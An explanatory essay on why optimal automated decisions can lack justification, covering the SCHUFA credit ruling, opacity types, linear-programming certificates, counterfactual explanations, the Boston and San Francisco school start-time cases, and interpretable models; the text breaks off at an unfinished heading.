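# Explaining optimal but opaque automated decisions: why a system may be unable to justify a choice, and who must answer for it

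## Explaining a decision and justifying it

An automated decision is a choice about a person or case made by software, or by a person who mostly follows software. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such decisions to allocate credit, treatment, jobs and benefits. The software can often find the best option by a stated measure, but the people who run it may be unable to tell the person affected how it arrived at that option or why she should accept it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how serious this problem is and what to do about it.

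A German credit case shows how much a person can mean by asking "why?". A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a private company that rates consumers' creditworthiness, passed on negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. SCHUFA refused, citing trade secrecy, to disclose which items went into the score and how much each one weighed. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

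OQ's request runs into four separate questions:

- What did the system compute? It computed a probability that OQ would meet her payments, estimated from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. SCHUFA was willing to say this much.
- What caused this output? An answer would name the entries in OQ's file that lowered her score, and by how much. SCHUFA kept this to itself.
- Why is the rule acceptable? Somebody would have to defend refusing credit to one person because of how other people behaved, and defend the choice of characteristics that make those people "similar". A complete list of weights would not do that.
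- Who must answer? SCHUFA pointed to the lender. The lender could not have explained a score whose ingredients it did not have.

The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A German court had found that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the company with the information would have no duty to give it to OQ, while the bank would have to give her information it lacked.

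In March 2026 SCHUFA published a new score based on twelve criteria, including payment behaviour, existing loans and stability of residence, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reported. Consumers can now calculate their own score. The commentary *Neuer Schufa Score* points out that an open formula shows how SCHUFA calculates the score but not whether the calculation is fair, and that companies have until the end of 2028 to switch. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), companies can obtain additional credit data on request, and SCHUFA has had to defend itself against the charge that it is less transparent than it claims.

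*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly separates factual, normative, actionable and institutional explanations, and warns that giving one does not supply the others. Its "actionable" explanations, which OQ also wanted, tell people how to correct an outcome or have it reviewed.

### Best by what measure

A system's objective is the quantity it is built to maximize or minimize. An option is optimal if it is the best of the permitted options by that objective.

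Suppose a bank earns €100 on a loan the customer repays and loses €900 on one the customer doesn't (the figures are invented). If *p* is the probability of repayment, the bank's expected gain is 100*p* − 900(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. Lending to an applicant with a probability of 0.88 would lose the bank €20 on average. Although she would very probably repay, refusing her is optimal in the sense that it maximizes the bank's expected gain, which does not make the refusal right or fair.

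An explanation describes how a decision came about, and the arithmetic above does this well. A justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable under a standard from outside the system, such as lending law or a duty not to lend people more than they can repay. The 0.9 threshold is not such a standard, because it follows from the bank's own objective. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) takes the same distinction from the philosophy of science, which separates how a scientist arrives at a hypothesis from the grounds for accepting it.

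Organisations often explain a decision without justifying it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state their reasons when they restrict a user's content. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) collected 25 such statements from 25 platforms, used a language model to code them and checked the coding. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule the platform had applied. The sample is small, but the law requires platforms to write these statements.

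Accountability is a duty to answer for a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Brandes takes this definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to be a person or an organisation, because a program cannot pay a fine or lose its post. Contesting a decision means challenging it before someone who can change it. OQ contested SCHUFA's refusal to disclose by complaining to the data-protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. She lost in June 2020 and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, more than five years after her complaint.

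### What moved the decider and what favours the decision

Philosophers of action have more precise terms for the difference between explaining and justifying. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, and a motivating reason is a consideration that somebody acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the two with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. But a corrupt minister might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case the good reason for the tax is not her reason for introducing it.

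Some facts explain an act without motivating it or counting in its favour. Othello's motive for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. The fact that he believes Iago's story explains the killing, but nothing counts in favour of killing her.

Most accounts of acting for a reason require the agent at least to believe the relevant consideration, and an influential view adds that the agent must take it to favour the act. A credit-scoring formula turns entries in a file into a number. A missed payment lowers the number, which explains why a loan was refused much as frost explains a burst pipe. The formula does not believe that a payment was missed or treat it as a point against lending, so on these accounts there is no motivating reason to report. There may still be normative reasons for the refusal. If the applicant's income cannot support the debts she already has, that fact counts against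 lending to her whether or not it affected the number.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a weaker premise. They hold that we cannot access motivating reasons in models with very many inputs, and they leave aside whether machines have attitudes of any kind. In their example, an algorithm has placed a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney. People can argue about his place by asking how badly he needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed and whether race affected the ranking. Babic and colleagues conclude that Tom has a right to a justification, not to an explanation.

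Citing only normative reasons can hide the fact that a decision was right by luck, as an example in the encyclopedia entry shows. Someone sees a stopped clock that shows five and leaves for an appointment, and it happens to be five. The time was a good reason to leave, but it did not guide the person. Similarly, a model might refuse an applicant because of their postcode when the applicant is in fact over-indebted. That refusal is defensible, but the next applicant from the same postcode may be solvent. Anyone who wants to rely on a rule over many cases therefore has some reason to care what its decisions are based on.

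The people around the system do have motivating reasons. A bank's managers can say why they adopted the score, but their reason for having the rule is seldom a reason for refusing this applicant. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) wants the humans who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. He does not expect the system to explain its own reasoning, which he thinks would take far more moral autonomy than people now attribute to such systems.

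*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that there are good grounds for viewing some AI systems as intentional agents, which would give them reasons of their own. The best explanation of why a trading system made a trade rather than holding back, for example, may treat the system as choosing between options in pursuit of a goal. The argument is stronger for software that plans towards goals than for a formula that adds up points. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that the system had a motivating reason, as the corrupt minister did, and not that its decision was justified.

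### Three sources of opacity

People call a system opaque in at least three situations, which need different remedies. The distinction goes back to a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she aimed to match each form of opacity to the measures that could prevent harm.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. The owner of a system knows how it works, or could find out, but does not disclose it. SCHUFA's old weights were secret, and so was the formula behind COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes its use in a Wisconsin court. The judge cited Eric Loomis's risk score in support of a six-year sentence, and neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had calculated the score. Chesterman calls this proprietary opacity. A court order can end it, and so can a change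 of company policy, as the new SCHUFA score shows.

A system can also be opaque because the reader lacks expertise. Most people cannot read program code, and it takes a specialist to understand a large system that many people have extended over the years. Chesterman calls this complex opacity and considers it not very new to the law, since judges and governments have long called on experts.

Some systems are too complex for even experts to understand. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell, who traced this opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Chesterman calls it natural opacity and gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its own programmers could not explain how it arrived at its strategies. In the first game it played a move that Lee said no human would have played,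 and observers saw only later that the move had prepared the win. Although nobody was owed a reason for a move in a board game, a borrower who is refused a loan may be owed one.

Opacity is always relative to someone, and Müller classifies it by who does not know what the system does. It is "shallow" when only the people affected do not know, "standard" when the analysts do not know either, and "deep" when the analysts could not possibly find out.

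The main subject here is complexity that defeats even experts, and "opaque" on its own will mean that people cannot follow the path from input to output even with full access to the system. Sources disagree about how far this can be remedied. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) treats secrecy as the hard case and predicts that building explanation into decision systems can address the other two kinds of opacity, including complexity. Chesterman takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that courts can deal with secrecy, while naturally opaque systems may need new forms of explanation, an acceptance that some machine decisions have no explanation, or a rule that keeps machines out of certain decisions.

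### Why people ask for reasons

The most practical purpose of explaining a decision is to catch mistakes. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes a system that assessed sick and disabled people for a state-funded carer. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered "none" for a person whose feet had been amputated. Anyone who could see which answers had counted would have spotted the error at once.

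Reasons also help people contest a decision. An applicant who learns that a model marked her down for her age can use that in court. Other people want reasons so that they can plan. Górski notes that a rejected borrower can cancel some credit cards but cannot get younger, so a useful answer has to mention something the borrower can change. Planning also depends on consistency, because nobody can prepare for a rule that changes from one week to the next.

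Consistency alone does not justify a decision. The textbook chapter gives the example of a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The runners still have grounds for complaint, because shoe colour has nothing to do with running. When much is at stake for someone, using a criterion without a good reason for it shows a lack of respect for that person, even if the decision-maker is a private company that the law allows to be arbitrary.

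Finally, reasons let other people check the decider. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that requiring officials to give reasons partly makes up for the public's limited ability to watch them at work. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, quoted in the textbook chapter, argues that institutions demand reasons from human deciders because humans are inscrutable and prone to bias and error, not because anyone expects an accurate report of their thoughts. Her argument answers the objection that human minds are black boxes too, so it is unfair to ask more of machines.

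These purposes do not all require the same information. To catch the foot-problem error, someone needs to know the inputs and how they affected the result, while the runners need a defence of the rule and somebody obliged to give it. Legislators have chosen different items from the list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit but provides no general right to an explanation.

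### Four views

There are four broad positions on what to do when an opaque system makes decisions that matter. The first is to use only interpretable models for such decisions, which are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. The second is to keep the opaque model and use another method to explain its output afterward, which is called post-hoc explanation. The third is to rely on proven performance, as doctors do with drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. The fourth is that the institution using the system owes the person affected a justification, whether or not anyone can explain the model.

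## Why a system can find the best option and have no reason to give

How well any of these remedies works depends on why the reason is missing. The reason may lie in the details of somebody else's case, the designers may have had a reason but left it out of the program, or the program may have reached its answer by a method that never used one. Machine learning is only one cause, since even software that just adds numbers can leave a person without a reason.

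### Reasons that lie in other people's cases

Suppose an organisation has two posts to fill, X and Y, and two people to fill them, Ana and Ben. Its objective is to keep their total commuting time as low as possible. The commutes, in minutes, are invented:

| | Post X | Post Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 20 |
| Ben | 15 | 60 |

If Ana goes to post X and Ben to post Y, their commutes total 70 minutes. If they swap, the total is 35, so the software sends Ana to Y. She finds this odd, because X is closer to her than Y is, and she lives closer to X than Ben does.

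Ana's own record doesn't explain why she was sent to Y, because her commutes of 10 minutes to X and 20 minutes to Y are compatible with either result. She would get X if Ben's commute to Y were under 25 minutes, because her 10 minutes plus his would then come to less than 35. She would also get X if her own commute to Y were over 55 minutes, because sending her there would then bring the total above 70. She can't control Ben's commute, and she could change her own only by moving somewhere much less convenient.

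With two people, the reason is easy to state. Going to Y adds 10 minutes to Ana's commute and would add 45 to Ben's. The organisation can tell Ana this if Ben doesn't mind her learning roughly where he lives. With 300 people and 300 posts, the reason is much harder to state. Giving Ana the post she wants displaces Ben, who then needs a third person's post, and that person needs a fourth's. Whether the total commuting time rises or falls depends on the whole chain. A full answer to Ana would have to list many strangers' commutes, most of them confidential.

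Anyone who shares out a fixed number of things, such as surgery dates, school places or donor livers, cannot judge each applicant separately the way a lender with plenty of money can.

### A proof that is not a justification

The organisation can prove to Ana that the software made no mistake. It attaches a number to each person and each post: Ana 10, Ben 15, X 0, Y 10. The numbers have to obey one rule, which is that a person's number plus a post's number may not exceed that person's commute to that post. Ana can check the four pairs herself:

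| Pair | Sum of the two numbers | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and X | 10 | 10 |
| Ana and Y | 20 | 20 |
| Ben and X | 15 | 15 |
| Ben and Y | 25 | 60 |

Every way of filling the posts uses each person once and each post once, so its total commute is at least the sum of all four numbers, which is 35 minutes. The organisation's choice takes exactly 35 minutes, so no other choice can have a shorter total commute.

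A set of numbers like this is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone check that an answer is correct or optimal without following how the software found it. With 300 people and 300 posts, the number of ways to fill the posts has more than 600 digits, but the certificate has only 600 numbers, and a laptop can check it almost at once with 90,000 small comparisons.

The certificate comes from linear programming, the branch of mathematics that minimises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The problem is to minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0. Its companion problem, called the dual, is to maximise b·y subject to Aᵀy ≤ c and y ≥ 0. Any permitted y gives a lower bound on c·x for every permitted x, because b·y ≤ (Ax)·y = x·(Aᵀy) ≤ c·x. By the strong duality theorem, if the original problem has an optimal solution, some permitted y makes b·y equal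 to the minimum value of c·x. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, use this to test optimality by requiring that x and y are both permitted and that c·x is no greater than b·y.

Ana can accept the proof and still object that total commuting time is the wrong thing to minimise. The proof takes that objective as given. The organisation could instead have offered each post to whoever lives nearest, which would have given her X, or assigned the posts by seniority or by lot. It can defend its objective by arguing, for instance, that nobody should have to travel for an hour when a colleague can spare them the journey by travelling for 20 minutes. But that is an argument about fairness, which is not contained in the four numbers.

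The numbers themselves are not reasons either. The 10 beside Ana's name does not measure the strength of her claim, because a different set of numbers (Ana 0, Ben 15, X 0, Y 20) passes the same check and proves the same thing.

Strong duality can fail when the decisions have to be whole numbers, as when a health service either opens a clinic or doesn't, though it holds for filling posts. For most whole-number problems, software proves that an answer is optimal by ruling out all the alternatives in large groups, and the record of that work can be far too long for a person to read. Machine-checked proofs give the same kind of assurance for much harder claims, but they don't show whether the objective was a good one either.

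### Rationale that nobody stored

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, used several hundred if–then rules to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. A doctor could ask why MYCIN had requested some piece of information and see the rule it was trying to apply, or ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules behind it. MYCIN was therefore not opaque, since a user could follow its steps from input to output.

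The program MYCIN could not justify its rules. One of them advised against giving tetracycline to children under about eight. William Clancey, who worked on the project, discussed this rule in a 1983 paper. Tetracycline binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently. The specialists knew this, but the program contained only the age and the prohibition. The reason for the rule matters when a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work. A doctor who knows that the rule protects the colour of the teeth also knows when to break it, but MYCIN could only show the doctor the rule again.

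William Swartout tried to repair this with a system called XPLAIN, which he described in 1983. His test case was an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. He had a program generator build the advice program from two bodies of knowledge. The first held facts about causes, for example that high blood calcium and digitalis each make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. The second held general principles of treatment, for example that if a finding makes the drug more dangerous, the program should check for it and lower the dose. The generator applied the principles to the facts and recorded every step. If a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN could use this record to explain the cause and the principle in English.

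Although this improved on reciting a rule, it worked only for reasons that somebody had entered. XPLAIN could trace a lower dose to a principle about danger, but it had no record of why that gain in safety was worth that loss of effect. However much rationale a designer stores, the chain of reasons ends at an entry that the program cannot justify, and a person has to justify it instead.

People lose the reasons behind ordinary software in the same way, and with less excuse. A committee debates a cut-off for an afternoon and agrees on a number, which a programmer types into the code. Five years later, the number is still there, but nobody can find out why the committee chose it.

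### Perfect moves without a plan

A chess endgame table contains the right move for every position with only a few pieces left on the board. Programmers build it backwards. They list all the checkmate positions, then label as a win every position from which a player can reach one of those in a single move. Next they label as a loss every position where all legal moves let the opponent win, and they repeat these steps until they find no new wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws. Tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. To play perfectly, a program looks up the position and picks a move with the best label.

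A chess teacher explains a win in stages, such as cutting off the enemy king and then bringing one's own king closer, but the table contains only entries such as "mate in 41". In some positions with seven pieces, the shortest forced win takes more than 500 moves, and strong players can make little sense of most of those moves. A true answer to "why this move?" is that every alternative wins more slowly or doesn't win. But its truth depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which nobody can take in.

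People can sometimes work out reasons that the table lacks. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, with the defending moves taken from a table built by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. The manuals treated this ending as a routine win, but the defence was so strange that Browne failed to finish within the fifty moves the rules allow. He studied the ending for some weeks, tried again and won with no moves to spare. Another grandmaster, John Nunn, later turned table results into books of advice for human players. The advice has exceptions because it had to be short enough to learn.

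No one makes decisions about people by looking them up in a complete table, because there are too many possible situations and no agreed definition of success. But software that draws up timetables or assigns operating rooms uses a related method, discarding options in bulk once it has shown that none of them can beat the best one found so far. If a patient's preferred date was among the discarded options, the software can report only that the total score came out worse.

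### Weights that stand for nothing in particular

Developers of a learned model first choose a target variable, the measurable outcome the model will predict. A lender might choose whether past borrowers missed a payment within a year, which is not quite the same as what the lender or the borrowers care about. The model begins as a large set of random numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the records and adjusts all the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. A particular weight might end up at 0.37 because that value, together with all the others, lowered the error, not because anyone chose it.

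One unit of such a model might subtract a person's yearly income from her debts and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. For an applicant who owes €30,000 and earns €40,000, the unit outputs zero, and another €5,000 of income would not change that. For an applicant who earns the same but owes €50,000, it outputs €10,000, and another €5,000 of income would halve that. A person can still describe this unit in words, by saying that extra income changes the output only for people who owe more than they earn.

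A real network has thousands or millions of units. Each combines many inputs, and most get those inputs from other units. How much income matters depends on which units are active for this applicant, which depends on everything else in her file. Anyone with access can repeat the arithmetic line by line, but no single line means "her income counted in her favour", because the same weight can help one applicant, hurt another and make no difference to a third.

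Learned models also lack the kind of proof that Ana can check. The 0.9 threshold in the earlier loan example maximises the bank's expected gain only if the repayment probabilities are right, and a learned model's probabilities are estimates. Good results on past borrowers are evidence that the estimates are right on average, but the estimate for this applicant could still be wrong.

### Asking what would have had to differ

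Ana did learn something useful from the figures of 25 and 55 minutes. They are counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Computer scientists first developed these for learned models, such as credit-scoring models, and researchers have since applied them to optimisation.

Kurtz and colleagues take their main example from the World Food Programme, which uses linear programming to choose food baskets that meet nutritional needs at the lowest cost. Telling a supplier that the model left out her product does little to help her, because she wants to know how far she would have to cut her price. Kurtz and colleagues think that explaining the model and the solution method would not help either, because both are too difficult for a non-expert.

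They distinguish a weak from a strong answer to her question. A weak counterfactual is a change after which at least one optimal solution gives the person what she wants, and a strong counterfactual is one after which every optimal solution does. If Ben's commute to Y were exactly 25 minutes, both ways of filling the posts would take 35 minutes in total. That is a weak counterfactual for Ana, because giving X to either her or Ben would be optimal. A strong one requires Ben's commute to be below 25 minutes. If commutes can take any value, there is no smallest such change, because there is always a value closer to 25, such as 24.99 instead of 24.9. Similarly, the supplier might cut her price by only the weak amount and still sell nothing, because the buyer's software happened to select the other optimal basket.

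When two options are equally good by the objective, the objective gives no reason for choosing between them, and the choice may depend on the order of names in a file. Kurtz and colleagues recommend that the decision-maker then add an explanation based on a secondary criterion that was not in the model.

They also define a relative counterfactual, which requires only a result close to the original optimum. Suppose Ana's employer would accept a total of 38.5 minutes, 10% above the present one. Ben's commute to Y would then have to fall only to 28.5 minutes for Ana to have X. For linear problems, a computer can find relative counterfactuals in about the time it takes to solve the original problem. Weak and strong ones appear to be much harder to find. The changes that would work can form several separate regions, so a search that improves its answer step by step may get stuck in the wrong one.

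Finding counterfactuals is harder still for whole-number problems. In an ordinary scheduling problem, it may take very long to find a timetable that costs less than a million euros, but anyone can check a proposed timetable by adding up its costs. To check a proposed counterfactual, one has to establish that, with the changed numbers, no other option beats the one the person wants, and that means solving a hard whole-number problem. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that finding counterfactuals is one level higher in the standard ranking of difficulty than the NP-complete problems, which include the yes-or-no versions of many scheduling and packing tasks. This holds even when only one constraint in the model can change.

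The exact methods found the smallest change in 668 of 960 small test cases, which had 10 to 40 items. Each changeable number could move by at most 5%, and each computation could run for ten hours. In 250 other cases, no change within the limits would have worked. The remaining 42 ran out of time, and 32 of those had 40 items. The methods could handle larger problems when less could change. On route-finding problems with up to 262 points, they found a weak counterfactual in 22 of 44 cases, in 15 seconds on average.

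One example from Engelhardt and colleagues has ten items, each with a weight and a cost, and the task is to reach a total weight of at least 2,358 at the lowest total cost. The best choice is three items that together weigh 2,401. For each of the other seven, they computed the smallest change in the weights that would bring it into every optimal choice. In five cases, the change did not affect the item's own weight. One item, for instance, gets in if the three chosen items lose 44 units between them, which leaves them one unit short. If the items were people, those five would be told that they were turned down because others were slightly too good. Ana is in the same situation, and a counterfactual describes it accurately but gives her nothing she can do about it.

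*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) describes a program that solves the problem for many random settings of the numbers, fits a decision tree that approximates which settings give the desired result, and searches the tree for a setting close to the real one. The program finds good counterfactuals much faster than the available alternatives but does not guarantee the smallest change. A district might hear that 10% more residents would have got it a clinic, when 6% would have been enough. That explanation would be true but would exaggerate how far the district fell short.

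Goerigk and colleagues also warn that optimality can give "a false sense of explainability". Two competent analysts can model the same problem with different objectives, constraints or estimates and get different best answers. A counterfactual depends on those choices. The district can learn from it how many more residents it would need, but not why the number of residents should count for so much.

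Another method is to force the option the person wants and solve the problem again. The district then learns by what percentage a clinic there would worsen access across the region. Kurtz and colleagues advise using this method alongside counterfactuals because it is usually much easier to compute. It also comes closer to a justification, since it shows how much other people would lose, and the district can dispute whether that loss is too great.

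### Boston, 2017

Boston's attempt to change its school start times had several of these problems at once. The city was spending more per pupil on transport than any other American district. A bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start at different times, so the best time for one school depends on the times of the others.

Boston's school district turned to three MIT researchers, whose first program redrew the bus routes, letting the city take 50 buses off the road and save about $5 million a year. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the second program, which chose the start times. It began with a set of times, picked schools at random, found the best times for those schools while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this with new picks until nothing improved. On artificial data the results came close to the optimum, but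 the method cannot prove that a solution is optimal, and the problem was too large for an exact solution to be realistic. Martin told Route Fifty (*How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, 2019) that even the most powerful computers could not find a perfect solution to the bus-routing problem in a district of Boston's size.

The plan was a great improvement by the district's own aims. It would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, according to Kurtz and colleagues, and saved a further $12 million a year. It also gave racial groups almost equal shares of the popular start times between 8 and 9 a.m. But WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools would get new times. Some families learned in December that their children's school would move from 9:30 to 7:15 the next autumn. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters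 carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan on 22 December, within weeks of the School Committee's unanimous vote for change. In a letter to families quoted by GBH, he wrote that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) describes Chang telling a meeting about the cost of transport and the advantage white pupils had under the old times, while some of the audience jeered. Those were reasons for having a new timetable, but a parent who wanted to know why her own child's school should start at 7:15 needed to hear which other schools shared its buses and what they would lose if it started later.

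The program could have supplied part of that answer. When its search stops, changing any one school's time cannot improve the overall score, and the district could have told each school so. This would have been a modest assurance, because moving two or more schools together might still have helped. The district could also have fixed one school at the time its parents wanted, run the program again and published how much the overall score worsened. A run took half an hour in Boston, so doing this for each of the 125 schools would have taken about 63 hours of computing. The figures would have been rough, because a random search gives slightly different results each time.

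In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, the law professor Ellen Goodman points out that the district's brief to the researchers did not include any tool families could use to question the results. The consultation reached about 10,000 people, but it did not show families how the changes would affect them or let them try out alternatives.

Explaining the program's objective more clearly would not have met every objection to the plan. Joichi Ito, then at the MIT Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan, but he changed his mind after meeting the researchers, who showed him that nearly all the protesters in one photograph were white. As he explains in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he thinks people who understood what the program was optimising would have agreed that the new timetable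 was better on the whole. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People opposed the plan too, arguing that poorer households have less room to rearrange their days. It was objecting to the objective itself, which gave too little weight to disruption. Goodman notes that the researchers could have run the program again with more weight on stability, though the result would have been somewhat less equitable.

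### San Francisco, 2021

*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a different approach, which two of the Boston researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, they looked for schedules that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget. With a simpler estimate of transport costs, they could produce a schedule in tens of seconds. They narrowed more than a septillion possibilities down to a few thousand reasonable ones and put these into an online spreadsheet. Officials could then tick the constraints they cared about and see which schedules remained. The district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year.

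When thousands of schedules fit the budget, the reasons for choosing one come from officials. They cannot tell a parent that the computer left them no choice, because they chose the schedule for purposes they can name, such as ending the day at the same time in neighbouring elementary schools so that teachers could train together.

Officials may also not know what they want until they see some options. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested this with nearly 3,500 simulated conversations about ten San Francisco schools. One language model played a principal, parent or official with fixed preferences, and another proposed schedules with the help of optimisation software. After a single exchange, in which the simulated speaker tried to mention everything relevant, the proposal was the best one by the speaker's preferences in 17% of cases. After a full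 conversation, it was the best in 65%. Real principals may behave differently, and their preferences may shift as they talk. Still, a program that optimises people's first description of what they want will often find an option that fits the description best but is not the one they would prefer.

Too much else differed between the two cities to credit the spreadsheet for San Francisco's success where Boston failed. Boston's plan would have moved the affected schools by a median of one hour. The ten San Francisco schools in the simulations had been starting between 8:00 and 9:30, so each was within 25 minutes of one of the three new times (7:50, 8:40 and 9:30), although some may have moved further than that. A new California law on start times also required the San Francisco district to act. Because of the pandemic, its schools were teaching online when officials drew up the new timetable,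 so families had no normal routine to disrupt.

A majority of the nearly 28,000 elementary-school families and staff in a later survey approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Patel (2023), in *Surprise? Parents might like changing school schedules*, analysed 6,304 responses, mostly from parents, and found that satisfaction averaged 3.26 out of 5. The average was 4.09 among parents who got their first choice of start time and 1.84 among those who got their third. A good process evidently did not console the parents who lost out, but officials who had compared thousands of schedules could at least tell them what everyone else would have had to give up for their preferred time.

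## The view that important decisions should use only models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can read instead of neural networks whose weights nobody can interpret.

Rudin mainly objects to post-hoc explanation, in which a second, simpler model is used to explain an opaque one. If the simpler model always matched the opaque one, nobody would need the opaque one. If it matches in only 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a defendant cannot tell whether hers is among them. Even when the outputs match, the explanation can be wrong. In the data on reoffending that Rudin has worked with, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a simple model based on race could largely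 reproduce a score based on age and record. But "because she is black" would be a false account of how that score was calculated. Rudin recommends using a model whose own calculation is the explanation.

This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate a whole model. A statement about one decision can be true without reproducing the model behind it, as Ana's figure of 25 minutes was. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough, partly because the numerically smallest change may not be the easiest for the applicant to make.

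Rudin also has two practical complaints about COMPAS, the reoffending score from the Loomis case. The score ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. It also requires more than 130 entries. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% if each form had only three entries.

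### Rules, points and curves

Rudin's best-known example of a readable model is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
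- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. The program proves that no other list it could have built does better by this measure. As with Ana's post, people can still dispute the objective. The list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no prior offences, and anyone who reads it can see that and object.

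A decision tree is similar, except that each answer determines the next question. Rule-based models can also be long without being hard to use. A lender might refuse credit if an applicant has a short credit history and one bad account, or if she has four bad accounts, or if she meets any of several hundred other conditions. The lender would only need to show her the condition she met.

In a scoring system, each fact adds or subtracts a few points. Doctors have developed hundreds of these systems by hand. Rudin gives one that a program produced, which uses five yes-or-no items to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release. For example, it adds a point for two or more prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over.

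| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which means a risk of 26.9%. Anyone can redo this sum, but finding the best whole number of points for each factor is a hard optimisation problem.

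Additive models replace the points with curves. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give the general form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, which people can view as a heat map. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients die, which gives a starting value of about −2.2. In Caruana and colleagues' model, being 86 adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14% if everything else about the patient is average. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least another 1.0, which raises the risk to 30% or more. A widely used version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds the curves out of many small decision trees.

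### Asthma and pneumonia

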